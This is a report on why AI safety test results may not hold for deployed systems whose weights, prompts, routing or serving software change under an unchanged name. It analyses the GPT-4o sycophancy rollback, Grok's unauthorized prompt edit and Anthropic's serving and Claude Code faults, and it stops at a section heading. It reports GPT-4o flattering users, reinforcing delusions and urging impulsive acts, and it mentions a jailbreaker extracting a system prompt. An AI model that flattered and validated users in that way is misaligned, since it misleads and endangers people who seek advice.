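# Showing that an AI system's safety properties held at deployment, not only at testing

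## What has to be shown for a test result to apply to a running system

Developers test large language models and other AI systems for safety before release. A typical test gives the system hundreds or thousands of prompts and counts how often it does something harmful, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Customers, auditors and regulators rely on the results, which developers publish in documents such as system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks). The test covers one version of the system over a few days. People then use the system for months, mostly through a website or an application programming interface (API). It runs on computers that the provider controls and can alter at any time.

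Suppose a test finds that a system has a safety property, and weeks later, at 14:00, a running system answers a user's request. The test result alone does not show that the running system had the property at that time. Somebody also has to show that it was the system tested, or that it differed only in ways that leave the property intact.

### The layers of a deployed configuration

The deployed configuration of a hosted AI service is the model and everything else that shapes the service's answers. Any part of it can change while the public name stays the same.

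- Weights are the numbers learned in training that define the model itself. A provider can point an old name at new weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, record. A host can also quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply.
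- The system prompt holds standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. Operators can edit it in minutes, and outsiders usually cannot read it.
- Tools are functions the model can call, and retrieval adds documents to the prompt. New documents in the index can change the answers even if nobody touches the software.
- Filters include safeguard classifiers, separate models that block or flag harmful inputs or outputs. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own API does not apply that filtering, so the same model behaves differently in the two places.
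- Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word).
- Serving software and hardware run the calculation. Providers move requests between machines and software versions, and small rounding differences can tip a close choice between two tokens.
- Routing decides which model gets a request. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. It trains the router continuously, on signals such as which responses users prefer, so the same prompt may reach one model this month and the other model next month.

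Most such changes are ordinary maintenance, safety fixes or ways of handling load. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that they need not involve deception or negligence. It also points out that the same name can refer to different configurations at the same time, because providers release changes in stages, run experiments on some of their users and apply different rules in different countries. The time of a request is therefore not enough to identify the configuration that handled it. An investigator may also need the user's region and account type, and the path the request took.

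Agents, which act over many steps and may keep notes between sessions, have more components for a test to cover. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists retained memory, tool policies and workflows as components that can alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same, and therefore recommends testing the complete configuration. It would be harder still to show that a test result applied to a model that kept learning from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that evaluators currently test a fixed object and the result stays valid until the next discrete update, whereas a model that learned continually would have no fixed period in which the result stayed valid.

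### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis give this problem a formal vocabulary. Let I be a set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of possible configurations. A resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

from each identifier i to the configuration r(i) that it leads to. The symbol ⊥ stands for an identifier that leads nowhere.

The resolution may depend on who makes it and when, so r(i; c) denotes the configuration that i leads to in a particular observation c. A context C is a set of such observations, defined by a time window, a jurisdiction, a population of users, or a combination of these. The resolution is stable for i over C, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C.

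A safety claim φ about the system called i, for use in context C, is then bound if two conditions hold:

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥.

Without the second condition, a name that never leads to anything would count as stable. A claim that fails either condition is unbound. It may still be true of the tested configuration, but a later party cannot reliably use the name to find that configuration.

Suppose a tester finds on 1 June that a model refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests, and the provider replaces a safeguard classifier on 10 June. If nothing else changed, the result applies to the system that ran from 1 to 9 June, but it has not been shown to apply for the whole of June. The 98% figure is still correct for the system tested on 1 June.

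On this account, every safety claim makes two assertions. The substantive assertion is that a particular configuration was tested and had the property. The referential assertion is that other interactions under the same name use that configuration. An outside observer can't easily tell which assertion has failed. If another researcher repeats the test later and gets a different score, the first score may have been wrong, the two methods may differ, or the system may have changed, and the system's name doesn't help determine which. An auditor who certified the system faces a similar problem, and must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly one with an uncertified system.

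The definition requires more than is needed to answer the 14:00 question. If the provider restored the old classifier on 12 June, the name was unstable over June, yet a good log could still show that the configuration at 14:00 on 20 June matched the one in the test. The definition is also imprecise about what counts as the same configuration throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when the name leads to "materially different" configurations, but they give no test for what is material. This matters a lot for services that shift requests between machines all day. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a label for the backend that came with each answer, kept changing even for dated models, but a changed label does not by itself show that any safety property changed.

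### Snapshots, hashes and signatures

Software engineers have several ways to keep a reference stable, and they differ in what a user has to take on trust.

A snapshot is a dated model version that a provider says will not change. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, while gpt-5 is an alias, a name that OpenAI can point at a newer version. OpenAI offers snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights fixed for each model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

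A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. The hosting company Replicate names each deployment by its hash, so an evaluator who wrote the hash down can later check that the served artifact is bit-for-bit the same. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text and that anyone can check with a matching public key. For example, if an auditor signs the line "the configuration with hash 7c1e passed on 3 June" and somebody later changes the date, the check fails.

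In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, a branch moves to newer code by design, much as a model alias does. A tag, like a model snapshot, should stay fixed, but only by convention. A commit hash can't be moved to different code, because it is computed from the content. Customers of a hosted AI system never hold its files, so they cannot compute the hash themselves. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore look to attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a statement of what it is running.

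### Two meanings of "the property held"

A claim that a safety property held in use can mean that the system was disposed to behave a certain way, such as refusing 98% of a class of requests. It can also mean that no failure occurred during some period. People easily confuse these claims, which need different evidence.

If a system fails with probability p on each request and receives Q requests, the expected number of failures is Q × p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to turn test results into operational risk. A system that fails once in 100,000 requests and serves a million a day will fail about ten times a day. If failures are independent, its chance of a day without any is roughly 1 in 22,000. Failures can therefore occur daily even when the failure probability is exactly what the test found. A system that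 fails once in 1,000 requests and serves 100 in an hour has about a 90% chance of no failures in that hour, so an hour without failures is weak evidence that the failure probability is low.

Evidence for a disposition comes from trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. In *R-BED*, a proposal for recording evidence about AI systems, Srivastava (2026) calculates that 29 clean trials bound the rate below 0.10, 299 below 0.01, and 2,995 below 0.001. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the system will receive in use.

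Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean test result is much weaker evidence when the harm is rare. She compares two hypotheses about a system, one with twice the harm rate of the other, after a clean run on 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean run cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds if the worse rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For the rarest and gravest harms, a clean benchmark is therefore very weak evidence about a system's disposition, even if the system has not changed since testing.

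Showing that no failures occurred requires a complete log of what the system did in the period and a way of recognising failures that seldom misses one. Which configuration was running matters much less here, because if every answer is on record and none was harmful, the claim holds whichever weights produced the answers. Gaps in the log undermine the claim, as does a detector that misses the same failures as the filter it is meant to check. One confirmed failure disproves the claim, though it would barely affect a claim of a 98% refusal rate.

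### What a complete record has to establish

For the disposition at 14:00, a complete record has to establish five things:

1. what the testers tested, layer by layer, in a form that a later reader can match against another system;
2. which property they found, and for which inputs;
3. what was running at the time in question, for the user in question;
4. why any difference between the tested and the running configuration does not matter for that property;
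5. that the record bears a true date and that nobody has altered it since.

These five are the yardstick for the incidents, technical schemes and laws that follow.

Published safety documents are often imprecise about what was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from it which dated snapshot produced them. Anthropic reported testing the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Of the nine model providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven published quantitative safety results, and none gave outsiders a way to trace an API answer back to the evaluation that describes it. A single rater scored the providers, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores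 were based on public material, so the companies may well keep better records internally.

A property also needs a stated range of inputs. Kaur sets three conditions for reasoning from a test to behaviour in use: enough trials, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness beyond the particular prompts tested. She adds that a harm rate belongs to the whole procedure, so changing how harm is elicited or scored changes the rate even if the model stays the same. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that success on a legal test may show skill at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about a supplied text. Both descriptions fit every scored item, but they imply different results on a request that requires looking up current law. Likewise, "the model" a developer tests and "the model" a customer uses may be different objects.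 Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because of how they had built them; a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

The hardest part is dealing with differences between the tested and running configurations, since there is nearly always at least one. Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. Under his default rules, a major change to a critical component voids the evidence, a minor change to it requires a retest, and a small patch requires a person to review whether the evidence still holds. A minor change to a peripheral component has no effect. This is more workable than repeating every test after every change, but the thresholds are illustrative and nobody has validated the scheme in practice. It also does not model the accumulation of many small patches,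 which is a serious gap for services that change in small steps.

Testers can also measure the difference directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, defines a drift statistic for two successive versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, for example answering, declining or passing the request to a human. In practice testers estimate D on a fixed set of requests. It can reveal changes that an average hides: a system may refuse 95% of harmful requests before and after an update and yet refuse different ones. A value above zero is no failure in itself, since the update may be an improvement, but it picks out the requests that need inspection. A value of zero is weaker reassurance than it looks. The statistic cannot register an answer whose content became harmful while its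 type stayed "answer", and it is silent on requests outside the set.

A signature shows who vouched for a record and that the text has not changed since, but the date needs separate evidence because a signer can write a false one before signing. Unless an outside party received the record or its hash at the time, a provider could learn that something had gone wrong and then write a backdated record that makes the earlier configuration look safe.

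## Updates under an unchanged name: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok

In late April 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT, changed its system prompt a few days later and then put an older model back, all under the public name GPT-4o. The new model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety problem because many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

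### From update to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April, free users had the older model back but paying users were still waiting for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

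Outsiders know the wording of Sunday's patch only through a leak. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, compared the system prompts from before and after the patch, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The patch replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. Training had put the tendency into the model's weights, and the patch was a stopgap.

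OpenAI described the restored model only as an "earlier" or "previous" version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the April update was known internally as HH and the restored late-March version as GG.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024. The March version is more plausible, because OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o in January and March and said it had reverted only the most recent update.

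GG, the version OpenAI restored, had the same fault in a milder form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI nevertheless kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had returned to a familiar version that it had not shown to be free of the problem.

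On this account, four configurations served ChatGPT users as GPT-4o within a week:

| Period | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Until 24 April | March version (GG) | Not patched |
| 24 to 27 April | April update (HH) | Not patched |
| From late on 27 April, until each user's rollback | April update (HH) | Patched against flattery |
| After the rollback | March version (GG) | Adjusted |

The last row is based on the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where OpenAI says it "also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production". If that model was the restored one, the service after the rollback differed from the service before the update.

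### Why the checks let the update through

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

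The checks before release gave mixed results:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily.
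- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

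The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well. A dedicated test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI failed to measure sycophancy before launching the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which was sycophantic. Better version labels would not have prevented the launch. A hash of the weights would only have confirmed that ChatGPT was serving the model OpenAI intended to serve.

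### What users and researchers could tell

The unchanged name was a separate problem for everyone outside the company. The release note of 25 April, which BGR quoted a few days later, mentioned memory, problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but not the new reward signal. When BGR's reporter asked GPT-4o whether it had become sycophantic, its first answer was no. Such an answer is poor evidence because a model cannot reliably compare itself with its previous version.

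Researchers had two imperfect options. They could test a dated API model, which kept a fixed name but was not necessarily what ChatGPT users were getting, or chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias meant to follow ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the March 2025 update went to the alias at once, while a dated version was to follow "in the coming weeks".

Even the API alias may not behave like the chatbot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas. They used both the ChatGPT website and the API aliases that OpenAI documents as equivalents, and two research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred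 users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to API results. They also found that the behaviour of one API endpoint completely reversed between tests two months apart.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the two graders agreed only moderately. Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the website and the API used the same base model. If that assumption is correct, the difference came from other layers of the configuration.

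Ristea and Mavroudis present the GPT-4o episode as a failure of reference and write that the update made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. Their own definitions support only the weaker conclusion that the update left the claims from those evaluations unbound, not necessarily false.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised several changes in its account of 2 May 2025. By August 2026 it had documented some of them:

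- It promised to test for sycophancy before release, and it published results with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main, the fast model in GPT-5, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and it does not say whether the published test used a different grader. The comparison is with "the most recent GPT-4o model", which has no date.
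- It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the standard pre-release checks include mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and OpenAI released it while promising further investigation. The addendum gives no score that would have stopped the launch.
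- It promised better A/B tests. For GPT-5.1 it used them to estimate how often the model gave undesired responses in sensitive conversations, which is closer to what was missing in April 2025. The tests were small and the margins of error wide.
- It promised to give expert testers more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first. The release notes record neither.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The notes now cover changes as small as fewer teaser phrases at the end of answers. The entries for updates to its Instant models between January and May 2026 list no known limitations, however, and the entry for a new personality prompt in January does not print the prompt.

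Announcements can also come late. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had unintentionally lowered a thinking-time setting for GPT-5.2, which it restored more than three weeks later. It deployed an update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and on 27 October published the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers that update.

These promises did not include giving each ChatGPT update its own public name. OpenAI clearly has names for individual versions, since the GPT-5.1 addendum compares gpt-5-instant-aug15 with gpt-5-instant-oct3. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but left the version in its Work and Codex products unchanged, so one name covered two versions at once. OpenAI disclosed this in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), but its *Model Release Notes* still had no entry for the change later that month.

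### Grok and the publication of system prompts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, and later published its prompts on GitHub.

If xAI's explanation is correct, the name "Grok" did not identify which system was running. A test of Grok with the approved prompt could have been sound and still not have shown how Grok was replying to users, because the deployed system was running a different prompt that xAI had not approved.

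Published prompts give outsiders a dated text to compare with the chatbot's behaviour, without relying on leaks. But a published file does not prove which prompt is running. An unauthorized edit to the live prompt would not appear in the public copy unless the company served the prompt directly from that copy. A leaked prompt comes from the running system, but the model may reproduce it inaccurately. Published and leaked prompts both show only one layer of the configuration. In the GPT-4o case, people who read the prompt found a suspicious line and blamed the prompt, when the cause was in another layer.

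The later Grok incident is harder to classify. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

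Their evidence for this is thin. They cite one source for the episode and describe no search of xAI's announcements or the regulators' files, so they have not established that nobody ever identified the versions publicly. They also make the stronger claim that the audit trail for regulators was "effectively broken", but regulators can demand internal records, and xAI may have logged versions that it never announced.

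If the versions are unknown to the public, outsiders cannot tell what kind of failure this was. xAI may never have tested adequately for such images, just as OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy. Or an earlier version may have refused these requests until a change to the model or its filters removed the protection. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need xAI's test results and a record of the configuration that produced the images.

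## Unchanged weights, changed behaviour: Anthropic's reports on Claude in 2025 and 2026

In the GPT-4o and Grok cases, someone had changed the model or its prompt. Anthropic has published two reports on periods when its Claude models gave worse answers for reasons outside the weights. The causes were in routing and serving software in August and September 2025, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026.

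Both reports are about the quality of Claude's answers, and neither measures a safety property. They are still relevant to safety testing because they describe how Anthropic, despite having full access to its own systems, took weeks to work out that its deployed configuration had changed.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and apps, and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimizations, so one model name covers several implementations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in this system.

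The first was in routing. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and the share began to rise. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-ups usually did too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short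 requests.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its API. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

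### How the most probable token went missing

The third fault also began in late August and was the hardest to find. It involved the step where software picks the next token.

1. At each point in an answer, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance.
2. Before the draw, the software discards very unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The most probable token should always survive this step.
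3. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads each of them over tens of chips. To rank the tokens, the software has to combine numbers from different chips.
4. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, which are coarsely rounded. The TPU's processor works natively with finer 32-bit numbers. The compiler, a program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, can switch some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable. In a simplified example, one operation puts the top probability at 0.501 while another has rounded it to 0.500, so a search for a token with at least 0.501 finds nothing.
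5. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the top token occasionally vanished at temperature zero, a setting at which the software should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround.
6. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch in precision. They believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they took the workaround out.
7. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To find the leading tokens quickly, the software used an operation called approximate top-k, which is allowed small errors among the least probable tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

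When that happened, Claude had to continue with a token it had given a lower probability. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change for that model too. It then switched to an exact version of the operation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

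### What the public record shows about one request

Anthropic's public notices were sometimes precise. An early one, quoted by Willison, said Opus 4.1 had been degraded from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Other dates are inconsistent. On 9 September, the status notice *Model output quality* (2025) gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault and called it resolved, although the rollout of the fix continued for another week. The postmortem dates the change to the sampling code to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

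The public record does not show which configuration answered a particular Sonnet 4 request at 14:00 on 31 August 2025. The request may have gone to a long-context server. If it went to a TPU, the output corruption may have affected it, and perhaps the compiler bug as well. The model ID was the same in every case. A customer can use the public record to list the possible faults and put a rough upper limit on the chance of one of them. Anthropic may have internal logs that would identify the configuration.

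### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code adds its own system prompt, its settings and the session history to the requests it sends to a Claude model. A change to Claude Code can therefore alter what users get even when the model and the API stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces about six weeks of complaints to three such changes. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

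On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some requests had taken so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

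In the same report, Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model itself, since users could still choose high effort, and Anthropic had explained the new default in the program. But Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it changed the default. Its own tests had shown that quality would fall, and it misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change introduced a caching bug. A language model does not retain earlier requests, so Claude Code sends the session's history again each time, including the model's earlier reasoning. To avoid reprocessing the same text, Anthropic caches recently processed text and drops it after a period of inactivity. On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn and kept only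 the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. It went on editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it also added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

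The 3% drop is weaker evidence than the dates and mechanisms. Anthropic gives no number of questions or margin of error, and it does not say whether the figure is in percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, across 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Anthropic also found the drop after looking at several evaluations, which raises the odds of a chance result. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop. Even if the result was noise, withdrawing one line of a prompt did little harm.

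Users had no easy way to confirm the reversal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who said the prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after the reversal. It also quotes a commenter who objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmarks run with an older one, and who asked the company to at least tell users.

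### Why the checks missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has its engineers make spot checks, and tries changes on a small group of users. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may annoy a user without changing the final score on a coding task.

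Each fault also affected only part of the traffic. In August 2025 the symptoms differed by model and platform, and many users saw no problem. Two deployments within a day of each other introduced two more faults while the first was still active. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. In 2026 the three changes again reached different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline.

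In 2026 many Anthropic staff used builds of Claude Code meant for testing new features, rather than the builds customers used. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. According to Anthropic, the faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and finding the cause took more than a week.

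Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its work on the bugs in 2025. The rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

People outside Anthropic could examine logs that users already had. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had previously studied code before changing it but had shifted to editing first. Her findings fit the causes that Anthropic later named, but Anthropic did not confirm all of her findings in its report.

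Complaints are not always traced to a clear fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of similar reports by OpenAI's team for Codex, its programming tool. The team found several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

### How many answers it takes to detect a regression

Suppose a model answers 80% of a class of questions correctly and a fault lowers this to 77%. A tester puts one set of questions to the old configuration and a separate set to the new one. The number of independent answers needed from each is

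n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 answers from each configuration. Many benchmarks are smaller than this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

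The calculation assumes that the fault affects every request. If it affects only a share f, the overall fall in accuracy is multiplied by f, and the number of answers needed is multiplied by roughly 1/f². For example, if 0.8% of requests are affected and accuracy among them falls from 80% to 77%, the overall rate falls by 0.024 points, to 79.976%. The table applies the formula to the shares of requests affected by Anthropic's routing fault. The falls in accuracy are invented, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were.

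| Success rate among affected requests | All requests affected | 16% affected | 0.8% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 77% | 2,900 | 110,000 | 44 million |
| Falls from 80% to 60% | 80 | 2,600 | 980,000 |
| Falls from 80% to 0% | A handful | 180 | 62,000 |

Even if every misrouted request had failed, a tester looking only at the average would have needed about 62,000 answers from each configuration to detect the drop in early August. If the tester had sent 1,000 questions through the live service, about eight would have been misrouted, compared with none if they had gone straight to correctly configured servers.

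If testers put the same questions to both configurations and compare the results question by question, they can remove much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. The example assumes that testers can read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which they can't do for a long coding task.

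*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this method to pass-or-fail scores. It leaves out every question on which both configurations pass or both fail. Of the remaining questions, the old configuration passes b and the new one passes c. If the two are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to count towards b or c. A b much larger than c is evidence that the new configuration is worse. If 10% of scores differ between the two, a test of about 870 questions is enough to detect a three-point fall with the same error rates as above.

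They tested the method on open models and flagged a fall of only 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions. That result is borderline, because they raise an alarm if any one of three tests crosses the 5% line, and only two of the three did. Even with randomness in sampling switched off, rerunning an unchanged model changed 1.3% of its scores, and moving it to another type of chip changed 2.7%. The drift statistic D described earlier may therefore be above zero for harmless reasons, and testers need to measure this background variation before they treat a change as a warning.

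When several questions concern the same passage, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on one reading test, so testers would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. Sticky routing has a similar effect because a hundred requests in one conversation may all reach the same server, and so provide little more evidence about routing than a single request.

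### Canary releases and tests on the live service

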